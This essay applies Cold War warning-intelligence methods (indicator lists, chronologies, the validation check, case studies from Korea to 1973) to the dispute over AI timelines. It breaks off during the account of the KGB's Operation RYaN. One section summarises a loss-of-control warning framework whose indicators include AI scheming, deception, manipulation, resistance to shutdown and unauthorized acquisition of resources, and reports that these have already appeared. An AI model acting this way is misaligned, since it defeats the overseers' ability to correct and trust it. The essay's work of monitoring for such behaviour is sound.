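# Designing indicator lists that would update AI timeline skeptics and believers alike

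## What an indicator list is and what skeptics and believers dispute

An indicator list names, in advance, observable events that would help show which of several possible futures is arriving. American intelligence agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948 to catch signs that the Soviet Union was preparing for war, as Grabo recounts in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). Forecasters now want similar lists for artificial intelligence because informed people disagree by decades about when AI will match or exceed humans at nearly all work. Believers expect AI to outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work within about a decade. Skeptics expect this to take several decades or more, or doubt that present methods will ever achieve it.

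### Indicators and indications

Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, distinguished indicators from indications. An indicator is a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take while preparing for hostilities. Analysts put these expected steps on the indicator list. An indication is information suggesting that the adversary is taking such a step. It can be a photograph, a broadcast, a troop movement, or sometimes the absence of something. For AI, an indicator is an event or measurement, named in advance, that observers should see if a given future is arriving, and an indication is an observation that matches it.

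If a list includes the call-up of reservists, that call-up is an indicator, and it stays on the list whether or not anything happens. A report that the army has issued new cards to its reservists is an indication, though a weak one. As Grabo pointed out in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), the cards may precede a call-up, which may precede a partial mobilization or only a routine refresher course. The army may also just have changed its paperwork. Indications can also be negative. Grabo counted a continuing buildup of Soviet troops on the Chinese border as a positive indication of preparations for conflict, and a lack of mobilization alongside it as probably a negative indication that anything was imminent. A simultaneous offer to negotiate was ambiguous, since it might be sincere or a way to gain time.

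*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an online essay from the start of 2025, provides an AI example. It sketched a slow and a fast path for AI and asked what the public would see on the fast one. One of its indicators was that AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) would keep up a coherent plan over several hours. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. This is an indication, but its strength is disputed. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, objected that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that students write toy operating systems all the time, so the agents could have copied one. They still accepted the run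 as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

### The fast scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known statement of the believers' case. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI chiefly to speed up its own AI research. Its central quantity is a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, to which Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed about half of AI progress at the time. They attributed the other half to more computing power.

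In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, only much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier still rises only to 4, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor. More importantly, the company then uses its automated coders to train the skills that AI still lacks, such as judgment about which experiments to run, and AI comes to surpass all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. The scenario based the early date on a trend from the evaluation group METR, in which the length of coding tasks that AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

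The title of *AI 2027* is slightly misleading about the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do everything people can), but that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague stories are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, that counts only mildly against the believers, because they thought one was less than 50% likely by then.

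The AI Futures Project team would find it hard to give up the claim that AI will enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their critics, they expected this cycle to begin some time in the following two to ten years.

### The slow scenario

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and firms change how they work. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits and that faster invention does little to speed up adoption.

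Electrification is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw little gain until they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring and training. A second argument is that learning from the real world can be slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought in better data, but this took over two decades because safety limits how far each round can go beyond the one before. Heavy publicity can also make AI use look greater than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

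Narayanan and Kapoor add in their essay that all this would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told the new converts in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis never depended on capabilities stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the label "skeptics", writing that their view could pass for skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. Their complaint is fair, but the word is convenient shorthand.

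Believers argue that the boldest users determine the pace of AI adoption and that cautious ones hardly matter. The AI Futures Project replied that hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. More important for its scenario, the first heavy users would be the AI companies themselves, then government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone, so the self-improvement loop could be completed while most of the economy had barely changed its habits. The two sides' evidence is less contradictory than it sounds, because the 76% includes doctors who consult a chatbot once a month as well as those who consult it for every patient. A count of work hours would distinguish between them.

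Skeptics and believers still disagree widely about self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI, where a better technical design cannot remove them. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The AI Futures Project does not predict a discontinuity either, but its curves are very steep. An indicator based on discontinuity would therefore first need a definition of how steep a curve must be to count as one.

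Many people hold views between the two camps. The journalist Derek Thompson, who called the "normal" essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI, accepts its account of slow effects on jobs but, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, finds the risks of misuse far more alarming than they do. The 2025 indicators essay describes transformative AI before the end of 2028 as hard to imagine, even on the fast path. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews tends to produce inconsistent views, but they grant that a person can coherently accept their economics without their views on safety. They have also worked with the *AI 2027* authors on a joint statement of common ground.

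### What "timelines" covers

Skeptics and believers disagree partly because the word "timelines" covers three questions: what AI can do, how widely people use it, and what it changes. The first needs tests and trials, the second needs surveys of working hours, and the third needs statistics on productivity and employment. Narayanan points out in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

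Definitions of AGI also differ between the questions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance of happening by 2040. The indicators essay required AI that could cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Someone could expect AI to pass the exams this decade and meet the economic definition after 2050 without contradiction. An indicator list therefore has to specify which question each indicator bears on.

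AI has become much more capable since both camps wrote. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, has largely solved many tests that were hard in 2025, and has solved famous open problems in mathematics. So whether an agent can keep to a plan for several hours was a sensible indicator at the start of 2025, but it has already been met.

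### Odds, and what a good list must do

A simple rule describes how much an observation ought to change someone's mind. Take a household case. You wonder whether a neighbor has gone away for the weekend, and from habit you put the odds at 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance. These starting odds are your prior. In the evening you notice a parcel still lying on the doorstep. If the neighbor were away, you would expect to see that 80% of the time; if the neighbor were at home, 10% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

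new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so the new odds are 1/3 × 8, or 8 to 3, and the chance that the neighbor is away has risen to about 73%.

An empty doorstep would also have been evidence. You would expect no parcel 20% of the time with the neighbor away and 90% of the time with the neighbor at home, a ratio of about 0.22, so the chance that the neighbor was away would have dropped to about 7%. A wet roof would have had a ratio of 1 and left the chance unchanged, because rain falls on empty and occupied houses alike.

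The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the fast AI scenario is true, divided by its probability if the slow one is true. An impressive new record on a mathematics test may still have a ratio near 1 for Narayanan and Kapoor, who told readers that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should make nobody more doubtful of their view. Slow uptake of AI in ordinary firms is similarly weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which expects the decisive events inside a few companies. A list made up only of test scores, or only of adoption figures, would therefore fail to change one camp's view. A good list needs events whose likelihood ratio is well away from 1 by each camp's own estimate.

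Both camps also have to accept the list before any results come in. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, opens with a peacetime session at which officers were writing a plan together. One officer proposed that the plan should define "unambiguous warning", and everyone agreed. But when they each described what they would count as an unmistakable indicator of approaching conflict, they all disputed one another's definitions, with growing bitterness, for more than ninety minutes.

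## How intelligence analysts build an indicator list

Analysts who watched the Soviet Union for signs of war began their lists by working out what a country has to do before it can fight. They broke that down into steps someone might notice, then told people where to look. Grabo described this procedure in the early 1970s in a classified textbook for analysts and their supervisors.

### What an attacker has to do

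Some steps can be deduced by logic, since an attacker must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order. For more specific steps, Grabo's list makers turned to the adversary's doctrine, because staff officers tend to do what their schools taught them. If a unit's mobilization plan calls for taking trucks from a local firm, they will very probably disappear from the firm before the unit fights. If the law lets the army recall reservists for only three months in peacetime, keeping them longer suggests a secret wartime decree.

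List makers also studied what the same country had done in earlier crises. Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace this. Analysts learn more from a crisis that ended in fighting than from one that didn't, because nobody can doubt that the preparations were real. Recent cases are also more useful than old ones, since armies change their habits. American analysts refined several of their lists after watching the Soviet Union prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

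Analysts have to choose whether to list only the steps an adversary must take before attacking. Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for hostilities. Grabo also included steps that an adversary might take but doesn't have to. The strict definition produces a shorter list, and if a step on it has not happened, analysts can conclude that the adversary is not ready to attack. They learn much less from the absence of an optional step.

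Patton also wanted list makers to answer harder questions. Which steps would a government take only after deciding on war? What sort of information would analysts accept as evidence that a step was under way? And how, in a crisis, could they tell precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack?

The lists grew long. A list might have a dozen or more entries for separate parts of "mobilization of manpower" instead of a single one. Grabo kept even steps that analysts would probably never detect, since a collector might get lucky and spot one.

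### A sample of real indicators

The U.S. Air Force's *Indications List*, from the early Cold War, has 373 numbered entries. The first 290 concern Soviet preparations for general war, and the other 83 concern an atomic air attack on the continental United States. Here are some of them in paraphrase.

| Field | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Armed forces | Older men replace young ones in units that guard fixed sites |
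| Armed forces | Military families leave the border areas |
| Air forces | Training programs end early, and senior commanders make "final" inspections |
| Science | Basic research shrinks while short-range military research grows |
| Civil defense | Street signs disappear |
| Politics | Foreign representatives suddenly face new travel restrictions |
| Economy | Soviet buyers seek large amounts of American and British currency |
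| Atomic attack | Large stocks of aviation fuel leave the reserves |
| Atomic attack | Large quantities of burn ointment move to a bomber base |

The entries vary in quality. Burn ointment at a bomber base is specific and has few obvious peaceful explanations. But dozens of entries depend on words such as "increased" and "unusual", which mean nothing until someone has recorded what is usual. Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, warned that the baseline keeps moving, so what was abnormal one year becomes normal the next. The Soviet Union had no year-round surface squadron in the Mediterranean before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, but soon afterward it always had one there, and sightings that would once have alarmed analysts became routine.

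The entry on early training and final inspections also appears three times in the list, once each for the air, ground and naval forces. An analyst who simply tallied matches could count a single order from Moscow as three indications.

### Lead time and collection

Patton grouped indicators into four stages. Long-range indicators covered the build-up of particular military capabilities, and medium-range indicators covered general preparations by the country or its forces. Short-range indicators covered alerting and positioning forces for specific attacks, and the last group covered actions just before or during the attack. The stages were meant to show how near the danger was and how far the adversary had committed itself.

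By the time Grabo wrote, most lists had dropped these stages. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May, whereas in Hungary in 1956 the whole sequence took a few days. News of an event could also arrive days or weeks late, so a step that looked recent could already be old. Analysts also dropped some very slow preparations from their lists, such as a program to build large numbers of submarines, which might precede a war by many years or have nothing to do with one.

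An indicator is of little use if nobody can see it. Patton therefore planned lists for particular kinds of observer, alongside the general list and the detailed ones for fields such as military medicine or the weather service. One list, for people traveling by rail, contained only things they could see from a train window. Another was for embassy staff in Moscow, who might notice on their daily rounds that some subway stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from the firehouses. Other lists named the installations and units where certain activity, or any activity at all, would matter.

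According to Grabo, collectors rarely looked at the list. When something ominous began, they needed exact guidance on what to look for in their own area and relief from routine requests. Grabo suspected that the list did the most good for the people who wrote it, because they had to think through in detail what an adversary would do. If so, believers and skeptics may learn something from drafting a list together, even if nobody consults it later.

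### Logging what arrives

Grabo trusted the chronology more than any other working tool. The analyst writes a line or two on every report that might bear on an attack and notes how reliable it is. The chronology also includes rumors, as well as actions by the analyst's own side that might explain what the adversary is doing. The analyst orders the entries by when the events happened. If five reports about separate units arrive over two months, the chronology may show that all five units became active in the same week, which suggests that somebody made a decision then.

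Critics complained that chronologies invite people to see connections between unrelated events by putting them side by side. Grabo granted this could happen, but replied that after a crisis, more of the information nearly always proved relevant than most people had thought at the time. This defense is weaker than it sounds, because such reviews start from crises that did occur, and nobody goes back with the same care over the quiet months in which equally suggestive entries led to nothing.

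### The Watch Committee

The North Korean attack of June 1950 took American intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Grabo recalled in *Warning Intelligence* that within weeks they had a joint committee that met weekly to review signs of war. It soon became known as the Watch Committee and lasted 25 years. For most of that time, its full-time staff at the National Indications Center worked on nothing else.

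Patton described a staff of 25 and a fixed weekly routine. On Monday the staff sent out a preliminary agenda. The agencies held their own meetings on Tuesday, and on Wednesday morning the committee went through the evidence for two to three hours and drafted its conclusions in the same meeting. Analysts in the agencies commented on the draft report on Thursday, and the printed version went out on Friday. Patton admitted that the routine was ponderous, but thought the practice helped in emergencies. Conclusions sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was called together.

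The committee could also warn in stages, first expressing general unease, then naming further events that would make war look imminent, and only at the end stating that an attack was coming. Staged warnings are useful in any indicator list because people can respond to a conditional warning before they are ready to accept a final one.

Other features of the system would be harder to defend in a dispute about AI. Patton wanted the watchers to assume, as a working hypothesis, that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to attack. That makes sense when a missed attack would be far worse than a false alarm, but a list intended to persuade skeptics cannot be managed by people whose job is to assume the fast scenario. Grabo also complained that agencies tended to come to joint meetings with settled "positions" and discuss those instead of the evidence.

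The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) noted that several studies had criticized the committee and its staff over the years. The government abolished the committee that year and cut its research staff substantially. Responsibility for warning eventually passed to a single official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning.

### Judging the whole

Grabo cautioned against simply adding up the matches, writing that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning". Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and analysts see only a fraction of those, so a low count may mean either that little is happening or that little is visible.

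The items also differ greatly in weight. A government can run a hostile propaganda campaign at little expense. Calling up half a million reservists, or moving several large formations hundreds of miles, is expensive and disrupts the economy, so governments rarely do it for show. Grabo gave such steps more weight because governments can bluff in less expensive ways. Political signs were more ambiguous, partly because a government has to take very few political steps before it attacks.

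Some of Patton's colleagues had suggested that a machine could store coded and weighted reports and return a "temperature" reading with a predicted time and place of danger. Patton was reluctant because the reports were uncertain and the weights would be even more uncertain, but he did not rule out the idea forever.

Grabo's alternative was to take each piece of information in turn and ask whether it was a likely preparation for war, for peace, or for something in between. Analysts could answer "maybe", or say that it had no bearing on any of these. Grabo did not think this required mathematics. Its main benefit was that people had to reconsider unpopular hypotheses with every report.

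A good record in quiet times can also mislead, because it does not show that the analyst would notice a change. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who reported every day that nothing was wrong would have an excellent record without looking at any evidence. The same is true of a forecaster who says each month that AI will not transform the economy in the next one.

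### Signposts and the validation check

Grabo's lists mostly described one future, in which the adversary attacks. Later analysts made separate lists for the rival futures. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) collected twelve structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that require analysts to write out their reasoning so that others can check it. One is called "indicators or signposts of change".

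The analyst starts with a set of competing hypotheses or scenarios and makes a separate list for each of the activities, statements or events to expect if it is true. The analyst then reviews the lists regularly to see which scenario best fits the observed pattern. The summary *Indicators or Signposts of Change* adds that this can "depersonalize" a disagreement, since the parties argue about shared criteria instead of each other's judgment. This is the technique's main attraction for a dispute like the one over AI timelines.

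Even when each scenario has its own list, the same event can belong on several of them. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson address this overlap with a validation check in their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010). The analyst rates how likely each indicator is under every scenario, on a five-point scale from highly likely to highly unlikely, and drops any indicator that is likely under all of them, however alarming it looks.

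As an example of the check, suppose analysts want to know whether a country is preparing to attack, holding a large exercise, or preparing to defend itself. The ratings here are illustrative.

| Indicator | Preparing to attack | Holding an exercise | Fearing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units leave their home bases | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Merchant ships leave foreign ports | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
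| Hospitals stock burn ointment | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Forces mass far beyond any defensive need | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The analyst can discard troop movements at once, although they are probably the first indicator most people would think of. The ships and the ointment help to rule out an exercise but cannot distinguish an aggressor from a frightened neighbor, which is the problem Patton raised about precautions. Only the last indicator separates an attack from both alternatives. An analyst who considered only two hypotheses, attack and exercise, would have kept three indicators and thought them equally good.

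For AI timelines, the check removes many widely reported developments, such as record test scores and larger data centers, because skeptics and believers both expect them.

### Do structured methods improve judgment?

The experimental evidence is mixed. Robert Folker (2000) had intelligence analysts make warning decisions on two well-documented past international scenarios. According to a note in Grabo's book, familiarity with structured ways of comparing hypotheses gave analysts an advantage.

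Later tests of a technique called "analysis of competing hypotheses" were less encouraging. The analyst checks every item of evidence against every hypothesis, much as the validation check does with indicators. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts who had just been trained in the technique and to others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities.

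Simple arithmetic helped far more than the training. Many analysts gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When the researchers corrected this and then combined the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the technique or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, and some evidence that it made judgments less consistent.

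None of these experiments tested an indicator list over months or years, so they are only indirect evidence about such lists. They suggest using a structured comparison to choose indicators, because it seems to help people see which information is worth having. It seems to be a poor way to estimate the final probability, for which combining several people's estimates worked better.

### What carries over from war to AI

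Analysts building a military indicator list can name the preparations an attack needs and check them against past wars. But strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply, has no precedent, and there is no agreed list of the steps that must come before it.

Disagreement about the necessary steps matters as much as the lack of precedent. In the *AI 2027* scenario, automated coding is a step toward everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful AI to depend on slow learning in the real world, which would put wide deployment much earlier in the sequence. Writing a list of "necessary" steps therefore means taking a side. Some requirements, such as a great deal of computing power, are uncontroversial, but they would fail the validation check because both scenarios include them.

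A second difference is that Grabo read military preparations as signs of a decision that a government had already made, whereas the arrival of strong AGI depends on more than a decision. Several companies have decided to pursue it, but even perfect knowledge of their plans would not show whether they will succeed.

Cold War analysts faced this problem with missiles, which were then new. Patton conceded that they had failed to produce a satisfactory list, but they hoped to write one once they had enough experience with American missiles and enough information on how the Soviets operated theirs. A declassified CIA study of surprise also treated "tectonic transformation" as a separate category from system shocks, with the atomic bomb as an example. AI forecasters can partly follow Patton's plan by studying how earlier AI abilities appeared and spread, but they have no finished example of the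 AI they are trying to forecast.

The closest existing attempt to apply the method to AI is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It adapts the method to warn of a different danger, in which an AI system departs from its authorized limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

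They kept the distinction between indicators and indications, and their list has seven indicators:

- scheming, or the covert pursuit of goals that its operators do not share
- manipulation of people
- deception
- resistance to shutdown or correction
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of a goal that only looked right during training
- gradual drift in the system's behavior after deployment

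Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also defined warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators. At level 1, indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, there have been isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At level 3, the incidents show a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have failed, corrective measures do not work, and the harm is large-scale.

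This approach borrows useful methods from intelligence analysis. Its warnings come in degrees, as the Watch Committee's did, and the level depends on where a behavior occurs as well as whether it occurs. A deceptive answer in a laboratory test would count differently from a pattern of deception across many products.

The framework has no equivalent of the required steps, though. Its indicators are kinds of bad behavior, and a system could show several of them without ever escaping control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared across controlled experiments, academic research and real deployments, so by their own definitions levels 0 and 1 have passed. An indicator's first appearance is therefore no longer useful as a warning, and people using the framework have to judge how frequent and severe the behaviors are. The warning at level 5, the top of the scale,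 comes late because that level describes a loss of control that has already happened.

They also had no past cases to draw on. The Institute for Security and Technology concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, and it relies on experiments and on comparisons with accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In the institute's *Q&A* on the work, Tkeshelashvili spoke of "known unknowns", risks that people know exist without knowing what form they will take. Someone who expects AI to remain controllable can accept nearly all the reported behaviors as faults that engineers found and will fix, while a worried reader will see them as early steps toward disaster.

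A list for AI timelines can still use the dated log, the recorded baseline and the test against rival scenarios, since none of these depends on past wars. It cannot use the steps an attacker must take, so its indicators have to come from what each camp says it expects to see.

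## Where warning lists failed and where they worked

Governments have usually seen many of the preparations for the attacks that surprised them. Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called clues that point to a particular danger "signals" and the irrelevant or contradictory clues around them "noise." On her account, American intelligence had plenty of signals in 1941 but far too much noise. Only the attack showed which clues had mattered, so investigators looking back find a clear trail that people at the time could hardly have followed.

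*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* recounts several clues that were misread before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On November 27, 1941, the US Navy warned that Japan might strike in any direction, but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. While the Japanese carriers sailed toward Hawaii in radio silence, stations on land sent false messages, and a US naval intelligence officer assumed the carriers were still in Japanese waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu saw a group of aircraft approaching. The officer on duty told them to disregard it because he thought the planes were American bombers arriving from the mainland.

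If Wohlstetter is right, analysts mainly need better ways to pick signals out of noise, but later cases only partly support this. In most of them, somebody had picked out the right signs, and the trouble began when people interpreted them.

### China enters the Korean War, 1950

In October 1950, American-led United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea and advanced toward the Chinese border. The CIA (1955) later reviewed its files and found that between July and November its collectors had gathered more than 500 relevant reports, and its bulletins had carried about 40 items on China's capabilities and intentions. On September 8, eleven weeks before the main Chinese offensive, the agency estimated that some 400,000 Chinese troops were near the border or moving toward it. It also noted military construction along the Yalu river, newly arrived aircraft, and propaganda that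 might be preparation for an open move. It still concluded that China would probably send only "volunteers" to serve in North Korean units.

The analysts believed that Moscow would decide whether China entered the Korean War and would not risk a world war. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose 2001) shows that they were wrong about who was deciding. Stalin asked Mao to avoid a large offensive against American troops, for much the reason the analysts supposed, but the Chinese leaders resolved to enter the war anyway, even without Soviet military support.

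Rose's chronology and the CIA's study together show how the agency's explanation kept changing.

| Date (1950) | What had come in | How the CIA read it |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 | Chinese warnings, passed on by Indian and other diplomats | Full-scale intervention is possible but "not probable in 1950" |
| October 20 | A report that 400,000 Chinese troops will enter Korea | Chinese troops are there to protect power plants on the Yalu |
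| October 28 | Chinese units have shattered two South Korean regiments | Only small, independent Chinese units are fighting |
| November 1 | 15,000 to 20,000 Chinese troops are operating in organized units | China mainly wants a buffer strip south of the river |
| November 24 | Field intelligence has identified 12 Chinese divisions in Korea | China could attack on a large scale, but nothing suggests that it will |

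The main offensive began that same day according to Rose, or two days later according to the CIA. Within about a month it had driven the UN forces back south of the 38th parallel.

Analysts changed their explanation with each new fact but barely changed their forecast. They gave some of the evidence far too little weight. In early November, the United States intercepted a Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea. Army intelligence estimated that this was enough for 30 divisions, far more than a force guarding a few power plants would need.

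The rigidity also had an institutional cause. All the intelligence agencies had agreed to the October 12 estimate, and the CIA's historians thought the agency could not easily contradict it without formally revising it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had made the same misjudgment. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee*, the committee admitted in a 1951 review that it did not yet understand how China's leaders thought.

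The indications method did not keep the Joint Intelligence Indications Committee from the common error of doubting that China would intervene. Rose records that on October 6 the committee judged that China had become more able to intervene but that its threat to do so was questionable. Some individual analysts may well have used the method to forecast the intervention correctly. Grabo maintained that they did, and that almost nobody believed them.

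### The invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968

In early 1968 the Czechoslovak Communist leader Alexander Dubček began to loosen censorship and party control. Soviet leaders were alarmed but divided over what to do. That summer the Soviet Union and its allies massed forces around the country under cover of military exercises. For the most ominous exercise, which began on July 23, the Soviet army recalled reservists and took trucks from civilian firms, two of the steps that American list makers most looked for.

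CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence* reports that Soviet troops who withdrew from Czechoslovakia in late July stayed just across the border and left their route signs standing. In early August, about two and a half weeks before the invasion, the agency's military analysts warned that the Soviet high command appeared to have completed its preparations to intervene if the political leaders thought it necessary.

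The "if" was accurate. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders had just met and announced an understanding. The Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia, and most of the Politburo went on holiday by the Black Sea. CIA analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders decided to invade only after those talks. For two weeks, then, a perfect observer with a complete list would have seen an army that was ready to invade but had not yet been ordered to.

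The next strong signs came on August 18, when Soviet military radio went silent across Central Europe and the Politburo held an emergency meeting. CIA director Richard Helms told President Johnson about the meeting on August 20 and said an invasion was probably coming. Johnson replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." He had private reason to think so, since the two governments were about to announce nuclear arms talks. That night 20 divisions, about 250,000 men, began to cross the border.

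The CIA's historians find it hard to see how Johnson could have had more warning. But they are judging their own agency, and they concede that most American analysts had expected Moscow to hold back and that the invasion surprised many of them. *From Spring Part Two*, a National Security Agency history available from The Black Vault, answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the episode was an intelligence failure. The military indicators worked about as well as such indicators can, but they measured readiness, and people kept hoping they would reveal whether Moscow had decided to invade.

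### The Arab attack on Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, put much of the blame on "obdurate adherence to what was known as 'the conception'". This was the theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, especially at the main airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

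The theory also determined where Israeli analysts looked. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a large bombing campaign, because Egyptian doctrine called for one. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, the Egyptians had dropped that plan after deciding they would lose too many aircraft, and meant to send ground forces across the Suez Canal first. An indicator taken from an enemy's doctrine becomes useless once the enemy changes the doctrine, and the analyst may have no way of knowing about the change.

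Egypt had also spent years getting Israel used to the signs that should have warned it of an attack. The Egyptian army had held an exercise near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so a troop buildup there each autumn looked normal. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilizing reservists for the 1973 exercise, and on October 4 it publicly released 20,000 of them.

Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves. Military intelligence gave its warning at about 4:30 on the morning of the attack and expected the fighting to start at 6 p.m. It started at 2 p.m., about nine and a half hours after the warning.

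American analysts had most of the evidence too. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) reproduces a September 29 report that described a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometer front, with all units due in position by the end of the month. On October 4, the intelligence agencies jointly judged major hostilities unlikely in the immediate future. On the day of the attack, they wrote that neither side seemed bent on starting a war.

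Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, reconstructed the reasoning behind these judgments. It held that an Arab attack would end in a disastrous Arab defeat, that any rational person could see this, and that the Arab leaders were rational and so would not attack. The weak point is the unstated assumption that rational leaders start only wars they expect to win. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could lose on the battlefield and still force the great powers to press for a settlement.

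In May 1973 the CIA wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so in spite of the military consequences. That spring, State Department analysts also concluded that the Arabs would probably attack in the autumn for political ends if certain conditions arose, which they later did. The official post-mortem discussed the episode as "A Case of Wisdom Lost". Shryock thought that earlier false alarms had made the analysts less responsive to new warnings, and that Israel's calm reassured them. They should have given that calm less weight, since it rested on a similar mistake and was hardly an independent opinion.

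Some writers doubt that one bad theory explains so much. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the idea to the commission, which Prime Minister Golda Meir set up shortly before an election with terms of reference convenient to her. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Meir in person on September 25, and Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* cites this warning in accusing the commission of bias. An inquiry that blames the intelligence officers' theory focuses less on ministers. Still, the American post-mortem found the same kind of reasoning among analysts who had no reason to protect an Israeli prime minister.

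### Operation RYaN, early 1980s

The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake and watched for an attack that nobody was planning. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike and ordered a worldwide search for evidence.

In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station detailed instructions. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later published them with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to watch for lighted windows and full parking lots at government buildings late at night. They were also to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain were not paid.

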